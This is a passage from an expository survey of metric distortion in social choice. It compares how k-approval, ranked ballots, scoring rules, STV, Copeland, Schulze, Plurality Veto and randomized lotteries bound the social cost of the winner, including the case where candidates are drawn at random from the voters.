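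Within the group, the candidate with the most wins can reach every other member in at most two steps, by beating that member or by beating someone who does. (This is a standard fact about tournaments, and is also why Copeland's rule has a distortion of at most 5.) One more step, from x, reaches the outsiders, so the winner can reach every rival in at most three steps. Kempe's estimate for such chains gives a distortion of at most 79m/k, which can be reduced to 12m/k with a sharper lemma mentioned in a footnote in the paper.

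Anagnostides and colleagues lowered the bound to 6m/k + 1. They showed that some candidate, though not always the one Kempe's rule elects, can reach every other candidate in two steps with the same α, which gives a bound of 2/α + 1 = 6m/k + 1. With 20 candidates and lists of ten, the bound is 13.

The constants matter more than usual here because a rule can always ignore part of the ballot. With k = 3, the formula gives 2m + 1, which is worse than the 2m − 1 from counting only first choices. Anagnostides and colleagues conjecture that some candidate always satisfies the condition behind the known distortion-3 rules within a suitable fraction k/m of the electorate. If so, we could treat everyone else as missing, and the formula for missing voters would give 4m/k − 1. That is exact for complete rankings but roughly twice the correct value when k = 1.

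### Two names in order

In 2026, Sun and Zhu determined the lowest possible distortion for k = 2 when the two names are ranked. It is 3 with three candidates, about 3.83 with four, about 4.12 with five, and exactly m − 1 with m ≥ 6 candidates. Adding a ranked second name therefore roughly halves plurality's worst-case distortion, from 39 to 19 with 20 candidates.

The rule that achieves m − 1 is almost 2-approval. A candidate who is the first choice of at least half the voters wins. If there is no such candidate, the one on the most lists wins. In the line election from the previous section, 99 of the 100 voters put o first, so o wins.

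Their formula from the previous section shows why this check is enough. If no candidate has at least half the first choices, the fraction f who rank any given rival first is below 1/2, so the term (1 − a)/(1 − f) is below 2. The most-listed candidate appears on a fraction t ≥ 2/m of the lists, so the term (1 − t)/t is at most m/2 − 1. The ratio is 1 plus twice the larger term, so it is at most the larger of m − 1 and 5. If a candidate with at least half the first choices wins, the ratio is at most 3.

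It is not known whether 2m/k − 1 is also exact for longer lists, given enough candidates. Sun and Zhu's proof reduces all possible metrics to a few simple ones, in which a single candidate is set apart from the rest. This reduction fails with three names. They give an election with four candidates in which one candidate's ratio is at most 6.2 under the simple metrics but at least 9.4 under another metric.

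The table collects the results for 20 candidates and deterministic rules.

| Names per ballot | Unordered: lowest possible distortion | Ranked: no rule can guarantee less than | Ranked: a known rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | ∞ | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | ∞ | 7 | 19 |
| 10 | ∞ | 3 | 13 |

The 19 in the row for five names comes from cutting every list to its first two names. The formula that uses all five, 6m/k + 1, gives a weaker bound of 25, and it doesn't beat m − 1 until k is at least 7. This is more a limit of the proofs than evidence that the third, fourth and fifth names add little.

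In practice officials need not wait for better proofs. For any set of ballots, a linear program can find the distances that make one candidate look worst relative to another, and officials can elect the candidate whose worst ratio is lowest. By construction no deterministic rule has a better guarantee on the same ballots. Anagnostides and colleagues applied this method to the Eurovision finals of 2004 to 2008, in which between 36 and 43 countries each ranked ten songs out of 24 or 25. The winner's worst-case ratio was between 1.18 and 1.41, compared with a general bound of about 15. In all five years the contest's own points elected the same song. (Each finalist country counted as standing at its own song, which can only lower the ratios.)

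As a compromise between the two kinds of ballot, voters could mark a favourite among k otherwise unordered names. This restores a finite guarantee, because officials can use the first choices alone. But without a full ranking, long lists would lose much of their value. If all voters name the same k candidates and divide their first choices evenly among them, the unmarked names don't help officials choose among the k, and the argument for one-name ballots gives a ratio of at least 2k − 1. For k = 10 this lower bound is 19, whereas fully ranked lists of ten guarantee a ratio of at most 13.

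### What a bit buys

One measure of k-approval's simplicity is the number of bits needed to record a ballot, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ballots a voter could cast.

With 20 candidates there are 190 unordered pairs and 380 ordered ones. Ranking the two names therefore adds one bit to each ballot, and it reduces the lowest achievable distortion from infinity to 19. A longer ballot isn't always more useful, since an unordered set of ten names takes about 17.5 bits, four times as many as a first choice, and guarantees no finite bound on distortion.

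Kempe proved that if all voters use the same b-bit code and vote once, no deterministic rule has a distortion below (2m − 4)/b − 1. Each name in a ranked list takes about log₂ m bits, so for ranked lists this bound is weaker than 2m/k − 1 by a factor that grows like log m. Kempe left open whether some unusual code with a constant number of bits per candidate could achieve constant distortion. Approval ballots use one bit per candidate, but the argument about identical ballots shows that they can't achieve it when k is fixed.

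### What a question buys

The number of bits in a ballot doesn't measure the effort of deciding what to write on it. To find her favourite of 20 candidates, a voter has to make 19 comparisons, keeping the better candidate each time. Ebadian and colleagues therefore count comparisons, asking each voter at most t questions of the form "do you prefer a or b?". They have in mind cases with far too many options to rank, such as Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's comments, and the training of language models from human comparisons.

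Nineteen comparisons per voter can buy very different guarantees among 20 candidates:

- Used to find everyone's favourite, they support plurality's guarantee of 39.
- Used for a knockout tournament in which the whole electorate votes on each pairing, they guarantee 11. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a general bound of 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 for m − 1 such pairings, and show that fewer pairings guarantee nothing.
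- With a method that Ebadian and colleagues devised, they guarantee 5. Half the voters name their favourites, and each name is worth a point. The remaining voters, in turn, remove a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have any. There is one fewer of them than of the first half (one voter may sit out), so a single point survives and its owner wins.

When t is less than m − 1, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is of order m/t. A counting argument gives the lower bound. The questions mention at most 2tn candidates in total, counting repeats, so some candidate a appears in at most 2tn/m questions. At least a fraction 1 − 2t/m of the voters therefore never answer a question about a. Suppose the other candidates all share one location, and the voters who did answer a question about a are halfway between that location and a. The remaining voters could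 all be at the other candidates' location if a wins, or at a if a loses. In both cases the distortion is at least m/t − 1.

Ebadian and colleagues reach that order with a method in which questions depend on earlier answers, both the voter's own and other people's. They also show that if questions may depend only on other people's answers, the order is still m/t as long as t is at most of order m/log m.

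| Questions may depend on the voter's own answers | Questions may depend on other voters' answers | Order of the lowest guaranteed distortion |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | m/t |
| no | yes | between m/t and m/t + log m |
| yes | no | m²/t², up to a factor of log² t |
| no | no | m²/t |

The last row most resembles a printed questionnaire. With 20 candidates there are 190 pairs, so if each voter answers one question fixed in advance, there is some pair, a and b, that at most 1/190 of the voters are asked about. Suppose a wins every comparison and b wins every comparison except those against a. Choosing any winner other than a risks an infinite ratio, because every voter may be located at a. But if a wins, all the voters who never compared a with b may be located at b, and the ratio can be 2 × 190 − 1 = 379.

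### What another round buys

Most of these limits assume that people vote once. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) studies how much less voters need to communicate if they vote several times. At one extreme, a single round with complete rankings allows a distortion of 3 but takes on the order of m log m bits per voter. At the other is Plurality Veto, which also has a distortion of 3. Every voter names a favourite, and then all the voters remove points one after another. Each voter therefore sends two names, which takes about 8.6 bits with 20 candidates. A ranked pair takes practically the same number of bits but can't guarantee a distortion below 19 in a single round. Plurality Veto needs about as many rounds as there are voters, because nobody can remove a point before seeing which candidates still have one.

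Their own method lies in between and guarantees a distortion of at most 2r − 1 in r rounds. Suppose there are three rounds and 20 candidates, each of whom is somebody's favourite. In the first round, all voters name their favourites. Officials then divide the candidates into four groups of five, and in the second round each voter ranks the five in her favourite's group. Plurality Veto uses those rankings to pick one winner per group, and in the last round everyone ranks the four winners. No voter ranks more than five candidates at a time, and the distortion is at most 5, whereas a single round of ranked lists of five can't guarantee less than 7. Frank and Peters reach 2 + √5, about 4.24, in two rounds with approval ballots, by using a poll of first choices to determine how many names each voter approves.

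Extra rounds can't reduce the communication indefinitely. Chen and colleagues show that a deterministic method with distortion at most α needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total from the n voters, even with two candidates and no limit on rounds. For a distortion of 3, that is half a bit per voter. With fewer bits, so many voters' preferences would remain unknown that the distortion could exceed α if all of those voters preferred the loser.

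## How k-approval compares with rules that use full rankings or lotteries

Under k-approval, a voter's first choice and k-th choice get the same score. Other scoring rules can give first choices more weight, and some use every position in the ranking. Borda does both, with points that fall by one per position from m − 1 to 0, but its distortion is 2m − 1, the same as plurality's.

### No choice of points gives a constant

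Borda's upper bound comes from a lower bound on the supporting share s, the share of voters who prefer w to o. A voter who prefers o gives o at least one point more than w, and a voter who prefers w gives w at most m − 1 points more than o. If w wins, then s(m − 1) ≥ 1 − s, so s ≥ 1/m and the ratio is at most 2m − 1. The argument fails for k-approval because a voter who prefers o can give both candidates the same number of points.

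Skowron and Elkind give an election on a line that attains the bound. It has five candidates, with o at 1 and the other four, including w, at −1. Eighty voters at 1 rank o first and w second, and 20 voters at 0 rank w first and o last. Candidate o gets 80 × 4 = 320 points and w gets 80 × 3 + 20 × 4 = 320, so they tie and w may win. The social cost is 20 for o and 180 for w, a ratio of 9.

In plurality's bad election with the same numbers, the extra candidates were close to o and split its vote. Here they are close to w, and they push o from second place to last on the dissenters' ballots, so each dissenter takes four points off o's lead instead of one. *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* traces Borda's linear growth to irrelevant candidates like these. According to its analysis, they raise distortion much less when voters rank with random error, and with enough error Borda's distortion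 in large electorates stops growing with m.

Skowron and Elkind prove that every scoring rule is open to some mixture of these two problems. Scale the points so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0. Put z candidates, including o, at 1 and the rest, including w, at −1. The voters at 1 rank the z candidates in rotating order, so that each gets an average of f points per ballot, the mean of the first z places. All of these voters put w next, for q points. The voters at 0 put w first and the z candidates in the last z places, where the average is ℓ points. Then w wins as long as the voters at 1 number fewer than

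(1 − ℓ)/(f − q)

times the voters at 0, and the cost ratio can approach 1 plus twice this number.

To keep the ratio low for every z, the points for each place must be well below the average of all the places above it. But each such drop lowers the average. If every drop were larger than δ, the average over all m places would be below 1 − δ(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m). The sum in brackets is more than ln m − 1 and the average can't be negative, so at least one drop is no larger than 1/(ln m − 1).

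The numerator 1 − ℓ could also be small, but only if second place is worth nearly as much as first, and then z = 1 already gives a bad election. Balancing the two cases, Skowron and Elkind find that every scoring rule has a distortion of at least

1 + 2√(ln m − 1).

No choice of points gives a scoring rule constant distortion, although the theorem is weak for ballots of ordinary length. Its lower bound is about 3.8 for 20 candidates, first exceeds 5 at 149, and reaches only 5.9 for 1,000. Nobody has shown that any actual scoring rule comes close to this bound. The best one in the paper is the harmonic rule, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. With m candidates, its distortion grows at least as fast as m/ln m and at most as fast as m/√(ln m).

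With 20 candidates, the construction above gives the harmonic rule a ratio of about 13.6, compared with 39 for plurality and Borda. The 13.6 is only a lower bound on the harmonic rule's distortion. A second choice is worth half a first choice, so candidates beside w help w less than under Borda. Vote-splitting also hurts candidates less than under plurality. If 19 candidates share a crowd of voters, each averages 0.19 points per ballot, compared with 0.05 under plurality.

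### Single transferable vote

Single transferable vote (STV), called instant-runoff voting when there is one winner, handles vote-splitting by transferring ballots. Voters rank the candidates. Until one candidate is left, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out, and those ballots pass to the next remaining candidate on them. In plurality's bad election, w can't win under STV, because even if w reached the last round, 80 of the 100 voters would prefer the other remaining candidate.

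Skowron and Elkind show that STV's distortion grows at most like ln m and at least like √(ln m). For the upper bound, they follow the votes of people near o. Suppose w is at distance D from o, and somewhat more than two-thirds of the voters are within a distance of order D/ln m of o. As candidates are eliminated, these voters' ballots can transfer to candidates farther from o, but not fast enough to elect w. So if w wins, a fixed fraction of the voters must be farther than this from o, which limits the distortion to order ln m.

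The bad elections for plurality, Borda and k-approval all fit on a line, so assuming a single left-right dimension doesn't improve those rules' guarantees, but it does improve STV's. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, prove that STV has constant distortion on a line and distortion at most of order d · log log m in a space of d dimensions. They suspect that the log log m factor is an artifact of their proof. When many voters and many candidates crowd into a small region with few dimensions, most voters' next choices must also be nearby, so their ballots can only transfer to nearby candidates in one round.

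STV resembles a series of polls in which each voter names one candidate, sees the totals and switches to another candidate if their choice came last. Anagnostides and colleagues also describe a different way of responding to the totals that always leads to a winner with constant distortion, although each voter still names only one candidate at a time.

### Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze

Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head majority wins, dates back to the thirteenth-century philosopher Ramon Llull. Cai and colleagues note that its distortion of 5 is the lowest of any deterministic rule that predates the metric framework.

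To see why, suppose that, ignoring ties, w has the most wins but loses to o. If o also beat everyone w beats, o would have more wins than w. So w must beat some candidate y who beats o. At least half the voters then prefer w to y, and at least half prefer y to o. With α = 1/2, the previous section's bound for two-step chains, 2/α + 1, equals 5. Copeland's rule also has a distortion of 5 when it is measured by the median voter's distance instead of the sum of distances, and Anshelevich and Postl report that no deterministic rule does better on that measure.

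Copeland's rule ignores the size of each majority. Munagala and Wang found a rule that uses this information and has a distortion of 2 + √5, about 4.24. According to Gkatzelis and colleagues, this is the lowest possible distortion for a deterministic rule that uses only the number of voters who prefer each candidate to each other candidate.

Taking majority sizes into account doesn't always help. Ranked pairs accepts majority preferences from the largest to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Schulze's rule compares candidates by the strongest chains of preferences between them, where a chain's strength is that of its weakest step. Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured in 2015 that ranked pairs has a distortion of 3, but Goel and others then found an election showing that both rules have a distortion of at least 5. Kempe (2019), in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting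 based on LP Duality*, shows that the distortion of both rules grows in proportion to √m. Some tables incorrectly list the lower bound of 5 as the distortion itself.

His upper bound rests on long chains. If at least half the voters agree with each step of a chain from w to o, then one step gives a ratio of at most 3, two steps 5, three steps 7, and so on. Under ranked pairs and Schulze, a chain always leads from the winner w to any rival o. At least a fraction p of the voters agree with each step, and at most a fraction p prefer o to w. The chain may be very long, but there are two ways to deal with this:

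- If 1 − p is at least 1/√m, at least that fraction of the voters prefer w to o directly, and the ratio is at most 2√m − 1.
- If 1 − p is smaller, we can merge about √m/2 consecutive steps into one, because at least half the voters still agree with all of them. Since the chain has at most m − 1 steps, about 2√m merged steps remain, and the ratio is at most about 4√m.

With 100 candidates, this rough calculation gives a bound of 41. Kempe's lower bound has the same order of growth, so better proofs can improve only the constant. These results matter most for Schulze's rule, which many organisations use. Its worst-case distortion is lower than plurality's when there are many candidates, but higher than that of Copeland's rule, which uses a much cruder count of wins.

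### Plurality Matching and Plurality Veto

In 2020 Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that some deterministic rule always achieves a distortion of 3. Their rule, Plurality Matching, looks for a candidate w for whom the voters can be paired off in a particular way. Each voter i must have a different partner j (possibly herself) and must like w at least as much as she likes j's favourite, whom we can call c. When such a pairing exists, the triangle inequality gives

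d(i, w) ≤ d(i, c) ≤ d(i, o) + d(o, j) + d(j, c) ≤ d(i, o) + 2d(j, o).

The last step holds because c is j's favourite, so j is at least as close to c as to o. Each voter appears once as i and once as j, so adding up the inequality over all pairs gives SC(w) ≤ 3 SC(o). The hard part was proving that every election has such a candidate.

Kizilkaya and Kempe's *Plurality Veto* (2022) finds one by the point-removal procedure from the previous section. Voters take turns removing a point from their least favorite candidate who still has points, and the candidate who loses the last point wins. The nine voters on the street from the first section would proceed as follows.

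| Turn | Ranking | Removes a point from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Voters 1 and 2 | A, B, C | C | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Voters 3 and 4 | A, B, C | B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Voters 5 to 7 | B, C, A | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 8 | C, B, A | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 9 | C, B, A | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins, whereas plurality elects A. Each point came from one voter's first choice, so removing a point pairs the voter who removes it with the voter who gave it. B still had a point at every turn, so no voter removed a point from a candidate she preferred to B. The proof relies on a pairing with this property.

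In this election B wins whatever order the voters go in. Five voters rank A last, enough to remove all four of A's points, and four rank C last, enough to remove both of C's. In other elections the order can matter. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) gives the simplest case, in which two voters disagree about two candidates and whoever goes first eliminates the other's favourite and gets her own.

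Kizilkaya and Kempe regard this as a fatal flaw for practical use, since it treats voters unequally. In their remedy all voters remove support at the same time and at the same steady rate, and the distortion is still 3. On the street, C would run out after half the time and A after 0.8 of it, leaving B. (A later extension by Kizilkaya and Kempe lets k approvals determine the starting points, but its distortion increases with k.)

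The guarantee of 3 assumes that a voter's cost is their distance from the winner. If cost grows with the square of the distance instead, the triangle inequality can fail by a factor of two. Anagnostides and colleagues show that Plurality Matching's guarantee then weakens to 10, and that the lower bound on distortion is 7 when the inequality can fail by this much.

### One name and a random draw

Under random dictatorship, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate on a randomly drawn ballot wins. Anshelevich and Postl show that the rule's expected distortion is at most 3 − 2/n, slightly below what any deterministic rule can guarantee with full rankings.

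To prove this, suppose the draw picks voter j. Her favourite is at most 2d(j, o) from o, so each of the other n − 1 voters is at most that much farther from the winner than from o, and j herself is no farther. The winner's social cost is therefore at most SC(o) + 2(n − 1)d(j, o), which averages to SC(o) · (3 − 2/n) over all j. If every voter is at the same point as her favourite, j's distance to the winner is zero and the winner is d(j, o) from o, so the factor falls to 2 − 2/n.

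In the line election where 2-approval has a ratio of 199, random dictatorship elects o with probability 0.99 and w with probability 0.01. The expected ratio is 0.99 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98. A fair objection is that a country holds the election only once, and with probability 0.01 the result would be as bad as under 2-approval.

Random dictatorship can't guarantee a distortion better than about 3 because it elects only candidates whom somebody ranks first. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* shows this with a star. Suppose that candidate c is at the centre of 100 arms of length 1. Each arm has a candidate at its tip and a voter halfway along who ranks that candidate first and c second. The total distance is 50 for c and 0.5 + 99 × 1.5 = 149 for any candidate at a tip, so random dictatorship has a ratio of 2.98. Plurality and Plurality Veto also elect a candidate at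 a tip. Under 2-approval, all 100 voters approve c, so the best candidate wins. 2-approval therefore does better than Plurality Veto here, even though it has no finite distortion guarantee and Plurality Veto has the best possible guarantee for a deterministic rule.

### Lotteries below 3

The star shows why a lottery must sometimes elect a candidate who is nobody's first choice to get its distortion below 3 by a fixed margin. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues show in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) that a lottery based only on head-to-head preference counts can't get below 3 either. The best such lottery, the maximal lottery, has a distortion of exactly 3. It is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a candidate and a randomly drawn voter picks the one she prefers. If one candidate beats every other by a majority, that candidate wins with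 certainty.

Maximal lotteries do well in the star, where c beats everyone else by 99 votes to 1, but badly in near-ties. Suppose 51 voters halfway between w and o prefer w, and the other 49 are at o. The maximal lottery always elects w, for a ratio of 149/51, or about 2.9, while random dictatorship has an expected ratio of about 2. Charikar and colleagues combined the maximal lottery with a variant of random dictatorship to achieve a distortion of 2.753, the first constant below 3.

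That record stood for more than three years. In August 2026, Frank's *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* and Ye's *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* independently lowered it to 2.5 with the same simple rule. A coin toss decides between the maximal lottery and a veto lottery. In the veto lottery, all voters remove support simultaneously, and each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to their average support over the process.

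In the street example, the veto lottery elects B with probability 0.53, A with 0.36 and C with 0.11. The maximal lottery always elects B, who beats both rivals head to head. The mix of the two lotteries therefore elects B with probability 0.77, and its expected social cost is about 1.17 times B's. Plurality Veto does better here because it always elects B, but its worst-case distortion is 3 instead of 2.5.

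Their proofs show how the two halves complement each other. It is enough to consider the worst metrics for each election. For any distance t, let r be the fraction of voters who rank some candidate above another who is closer to o by more than t. Summing r over all t gives twice the social cost of o per voter, and the lottery's excess cost is a similar sum. If its contribution at each t is at most γr, the distortion is at most 1 + 2γ. For the maximal lottery, the contribution is at most r and never more than 1/2. For the veto lottery, it is at most r².

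| r | Maximal lottery, at most | Veto lottery, at most | Equal mixture, at most | Mixture's limit divided by r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last column never exceeds 0.75, so the distortion is at most 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5. Ye shows that this kind of mixture can't do better, even if the weights depend on the votes.

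Further progress came from stable lotteries, which change the game so that one player draws several candidates from the lottery while the opponent chooses only one. The random voter then picks her favourite among them all. With two draws, the chance that she prefers the opponent's candidate to both is at most one in three, whichever candidate the opponent chooses. A single draw still decides the winner of the election. Cai and colleagues show that the lottery from the two-draw game has a distortion of 7/3, and that computing it requires only how often each candidate is the favourite within each group of three.

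*Draw, Then Draw* (2026) achieves a distortion of 2.1441 by randomising the number of draws, and shows that no fixed way of randomising it can get below 2.136. Cai and colleagues lower the bound to 2.1248 by choosing more flexible payoffs for the game. Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved in 2022 that no lottery can get below 2.1126, which leaves hardly any room for improvement.

These lotteries can give many candidates a chance of winning, including some whom most voters find unacceptable. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* proves that there is always a lottery over just two candidates with distortion below 3. In general its proof gives only a tiny improvement, but if half the voters share a favourite, the distortion is at most 7/3. No lottery over two candidates can guarantee less than 7/3 for elections in general.

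### Ballots and guarantees compared

| Rule | What the voter writes | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| k-approval, k from 2 to m − 1 | k names in no order | no finite bound for fixed m ≥ 3 |
| Plurality | one name | 2m − 1 |
| Borda | full ranking | 2m − 1 |
| Harmonic rule | full ranking | between order m/ln m and m/√(ln m) |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | full ranking | order √m |
| STV | full ranking | between order √(ln m) and ln m |
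| Copeland | full ranking | 5 |
| Plurality Matching | full ranking | 3 |
| Plurality Veto | one favourite, then one veto in turn | 3 |
| Random dictatorship | one name | 3 − 2/n |
| Best known lottery | full ranking | at most 2.1248 |

A longer ballot is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low distortion guarantee. Plurality and random dictatorship use identical ballots, yet with 20 candidates plurality has a distortion of 39, while random dictatorship stays below 3. A Borda ballot takes far more work to fill in than a plurality ballot, but Borda's guarantee is no better than plurality's.

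Length does matter for deterministic rules that collect all the ballots at once, but only if the additional names come in order.

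## How k matters when candidates are drawn from the voters

The bad elections for k-approval require candidates at positions where there are no voters. In the line election, for example, every candidate except o stands at −1, where there are no voters. Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017), in *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates*, exclude such elections by assuming that candidates are representative, meaning that each is drawn independently at random from the voters. Approving k candidates without ranking them is then enough for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of candidates m, provided k is a fixed share γ of m, such as half. The guarantee does depend on γ. If k is instead a fixed number, such as two, the guarantee weakens in proportion to m.

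### Expected distortion

Only the slate of candidates is random. The voters can occupy any metric space in any proportions, and a rule is still judged on the worst arrangement of voters. For a given arrangement, the expected distortion is the average of SC(w)/SC(o) over all the slates the draw might produce, where o is the best candidate on the slate. A rule has constant expected distortion if a single number bounds this average for every arrangement and every m. The number of voters doesn't matter because the model describes the electorate by shares of a population.

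The line election causes almost no distortion under this assumption. Suppose 99% of the voters are at 1 and 1% are at 0, and five candidates are drawn for 2-approval. Every candidate comes from 1 or 0, and electing one from 0 when another was available at 1 gives a ratio of 99. But if two or more candidates come from 1, the voters there each approve two of them, so no candidate from 0 can win. A candidate from 0 can beat one from 1 only if exactly one candidate comes from 1 and four come from 0, which happens about once in 20 million draws. The expected distortion exceeds 1 by about 0.000005.

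### No rule is worse than m + 1

Random candidates restore a finite guarantee for every k. Call the spot with the lowest average distance to the voters the centre, whether or not a candidate lives there, and let C be that average distance. No candidate's average distance to the voters is below C, and a candidate at distance x from the centre has an average of at most C + x. The winner's x can't exceed the distances of all m candidates added together, and each of those averages C, because candidates are random voters. The winner's cost therefore averages at most C + mC, and the expected distortion is at most

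m + 1.

With three candidates, this caps 2-approval at 4, whereas its worst-case distortion has no finite bound.

The argument does not depend on the ballots, so it holds even for a rule that always elects the worst candidate. A similar calculation applies to a rule that ignores the votes and elects the first candidate drawn. The winner's distance from the centre then averages C, and the expected distortion is at most 2. With enough candidates, plurality and 2-approval can do much worse.

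### A united small town beats a divided large one

Short lists fail when a small group of voters agrees on which candidates to approve and a large group doesn't. Cheng and colleagues prove this with two distant clusters of voters. A simplified version has 100 candidates, k = 2 and two towns thousands of kilometres apart.

The large town has 95% of the voters and the small town has the other 5%. In the large town, distances between addresses vary at random between one and two kilometres, so residents rank the local candidates in unrelated orders. In the small town, each address lies at the end of its own lane and all the lanes meet at one square, so residents agree that the nearest local candidate is the one with the shortest lane, but they disagree about the large town's candidates.

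About 95 candidates come from the large town and split its approvals evenly, so each is approved by about 2% of the electorate. Everyone in the small town approves the same two local candidates, who get 5% each, and one of them wins. Distances within a town hardly matter. The winner is far from 95% of the voters and any large-town candidate is far from only 5%, so the winner's total distance from the voters is about 19 times as large. Only 0.6% of draws include no candidate from the small town, so the expected distortion is also about 19.

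With 1,000 candidates, a small town of 0.5% is enough. Its favourites get 0.5% each, the large town's candidates get about 0.2%, and the ratio is 199. More generally, a small town with a share 2k/m of the voters usually wins, for a ratio of

m/(2k) − 1.

For fixed k, this ratio grows linearly with m, and the bound of m + 1 rules out faster growth. If k grows with m but more slowly, the ratio still grows without bound. With k = √m, for example, it is 4 for 100 candidates and 49 for 10,000.

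Veto fails in the same two towns. Everyone in the large town rejects the small-town candidate with the longest lane, while the small town's residents spread their rejections over all the large town's candidates. If at least two small-town candidates run, the one with the shortest lane receives no rejections, so a small-town candidate wins.

Now suppose each voter approves 50 of the 100 candidates. Large-town residents must each approve about half of their local candidates, so these candidates get approvals from about half of the electorate. Small-town residents make up only 5% of the electorate, so their favourites lose.

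### Why a fixed share of names is enough

The large town's advantage with long lists extends to every metric space. Cheng and colleagues prove this for scoring rules in general, and the proof is much shorter for k-approval alone.

Suppose a ball of radius r around the centre contains at least k candidates, and let H be the share of voters outside it. Every voter in the ball then has at least k candidates within 2r, so she approves nobody farther away than that. A candidate more than 3r from the centre is more than 2r from every voter in the ball, so only the share H outside the ball can approve that candidate.

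The voters in the ball, meanwhile, give all their approvals to candidates within 3r of the centre. There are fewer than m such candidates, so at least one of them gets approvals from more than (1 − H)k/m = (1 − H)γ of the electorate. The distant candidate therefore loses if

H ≤ γ/(1 + γ).

For γ = 1/2, this means that at most a third of the voters live outside the ball.

The other way a distant candidate can win is if fewer than k candidates are in the ball, so that more than (1 − γ)m are outside it. On average, Hm candidates are outside. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a given value is at most its average divided by that value, so the probability of this case is at most H/(1 − γ).

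So when H is at most γ/(1 + γ), the winner is more than 3r from the centre with probability at most H/(1 − γ). When H is larger, the probability is still at most 1, which is less than (1 + 1/γ)H. To turn these probabilities into an average distance, integrate over r. The integral of H is C, the average distance of a voter from the centre. The winner's average distance is at most three times as large, because the radius in question is 3r, multiplied by the larger of the two factors in front of H. The expected distortion is therefore at most

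1 + 3 · max(1 + 1/γ, 1/(1 − γ)).

For γ = 1/2 the bound is 10. The general proof compares the average score of the candidates inside the ball with the highest score an outsider could reach, and its constant for γ = 1/2 is above 100. Cheng and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant.

Some dependence on γ is unavoidable, as the two towns show when m is large. If γ is below 1/2, the small town wins with slightly more than a share γ of the voters, and the ratio approaches 1/γ − 1. If γ is above 1/2, it wins with slightly more than a share 1 − γ. Large-town voters run out of local candidates before filling their ballots, so they add the small town's favourites, whom everyone then approves. The ratio then approaches 1/(1 − γ) − 1.

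| Share of candidates each voter names, γ | Ratio in the two towns, for large m | Upper bound on expected distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 31 |

Very short and very long lists are both dangerous, but the table doesn't identify the best γ. The two towns are least harmful at 1/2, while the upper bound is lowest at about 0.62, and a different example or a better proof could move either number. (Frank and Peters arrive at a share of about 0.38 for a different problem, in which the candidates are arbitrary and have equally many first choices.)

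The true value at γ = 1/2 is greater than 1. With two candidates, approving half the list means naming one candidate, so k-approval is majority vote. In *Of the People*, Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe (2017) describe an electorate in which majority vote has an expected distortion close to 1.5. Just under half the voters live at one point, and the rest are spread over many locations that are at distance 1 from that point and slightly less than 1 from one another. They also prove an upper bound of 2 − 1/652 for all metric spaces, so majority vote between two random candidates has a slightly better guarantee than picking one of them at random, which guarantees 2. For longer slates, the bound of 10 leaves open whether approving half the candidates has a lower expected distortion than 2. Plurality Veto has a distortion of at most 3 on every slate, including random ones.

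### The exact condition for scoring rules

Cheng and colleagues identify which scoring rules have constant expected distortion. Scale the points so that first place earns 1 and last place 0, and let g(j) be the points that a voter gives to a candidate with j others ahead. For a number y between 0 and 1, let Y be y(m − 1), rounded up to a whole number. The expected distortion is constant if and only if some fixed y below 1 satisfies, for all large enough m,

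y · ∑ (g(j) − g(Y)) > (1 − y) · ∑ (1 − g(j)),

where the left sum runs over j from 0 to Y − 1 and the right sum over j from m − Y to m − 1.

In the ball argument, suppose a central region contains a share y of the voters and Y candidates, and one outsider is far away. Central voters rank the Y central candidates ahead of the outsider, and the left side of the inequality measures the lead this gives those candidates. Voters elsewhere may rank the outsider first and the central candidates in the last Y places. The right side is the largest advantage this can give the outsider. If the left side is larger, the central candidates' average score is higher than the outsider's, so the best central candidate also outscores the outsider.

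For k-approval the sums reduce to counting. If Y is less than k, every place up to and including the outsider's earns a point, so the left sum is zero and the condition fails. If Y is at least k, the left sum is k. The right sum counts the places without a point among the last Y, and there are m − k such places on the whole ballot. When Y is large enough to include them all, the condition is

yk > (1 − y)(m − k).

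Multiplying out the right side gives m − k − ym + yk. The terms yk cancel, leaving ym > m − k, or

y > 1 − k/m.

When Y < m − k, the right sum is Y, and the condition always fails. Since y(m − 1) ≤ Y ≤ m − 1 − k, we have (1 − y)(m − 1) ≥ k, and therefore (1 − y)Y ≥ y(1 − y)(m − 1) ≥ yk.

Altogether, k-approval needs Y ≥ k and y > 1 − k/m:

- If k = γm, any y above both γ and 1 − γ works for every m. For half the list, y = 0.51 will do.
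- If k is constant, any fixed y fails once m reaches k/(1 − y). With k = 2 and y = 0.99, that happens at 200 candidates. A y closer to 1 only postpones the failure, and the same is true whenever k/m shrinks towards zero.
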